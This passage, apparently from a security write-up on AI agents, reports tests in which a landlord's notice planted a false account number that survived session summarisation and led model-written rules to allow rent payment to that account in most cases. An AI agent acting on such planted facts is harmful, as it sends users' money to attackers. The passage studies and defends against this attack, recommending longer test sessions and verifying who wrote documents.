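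Stronger models recognised planted instructions much better. They flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that mentioned it, and the resulting rules usually left it out. They did much worse when the attacker planted a false fact rather than an instruction. In a test of this, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice, which stated a different account but contained no instructions. After the summary was written, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules written from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases, while rules written from the user's own messages never did. When GPT-5.5 wrote the rules instead, those based on the summary still allowed payment to the wrong account in 59% of cases.

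A policy that a model writes is only as trustworthy as the text the model reads. This problem appears only after a session is summarised, so the shop should include some test sessions long enough to trigger a summary.

A control that relies only on the user's own messages protects a recipient the user has named. It can't tell whether the recipient is correct when the user leaves the choice to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives. In that case, the control has to verify who wrote the notice.
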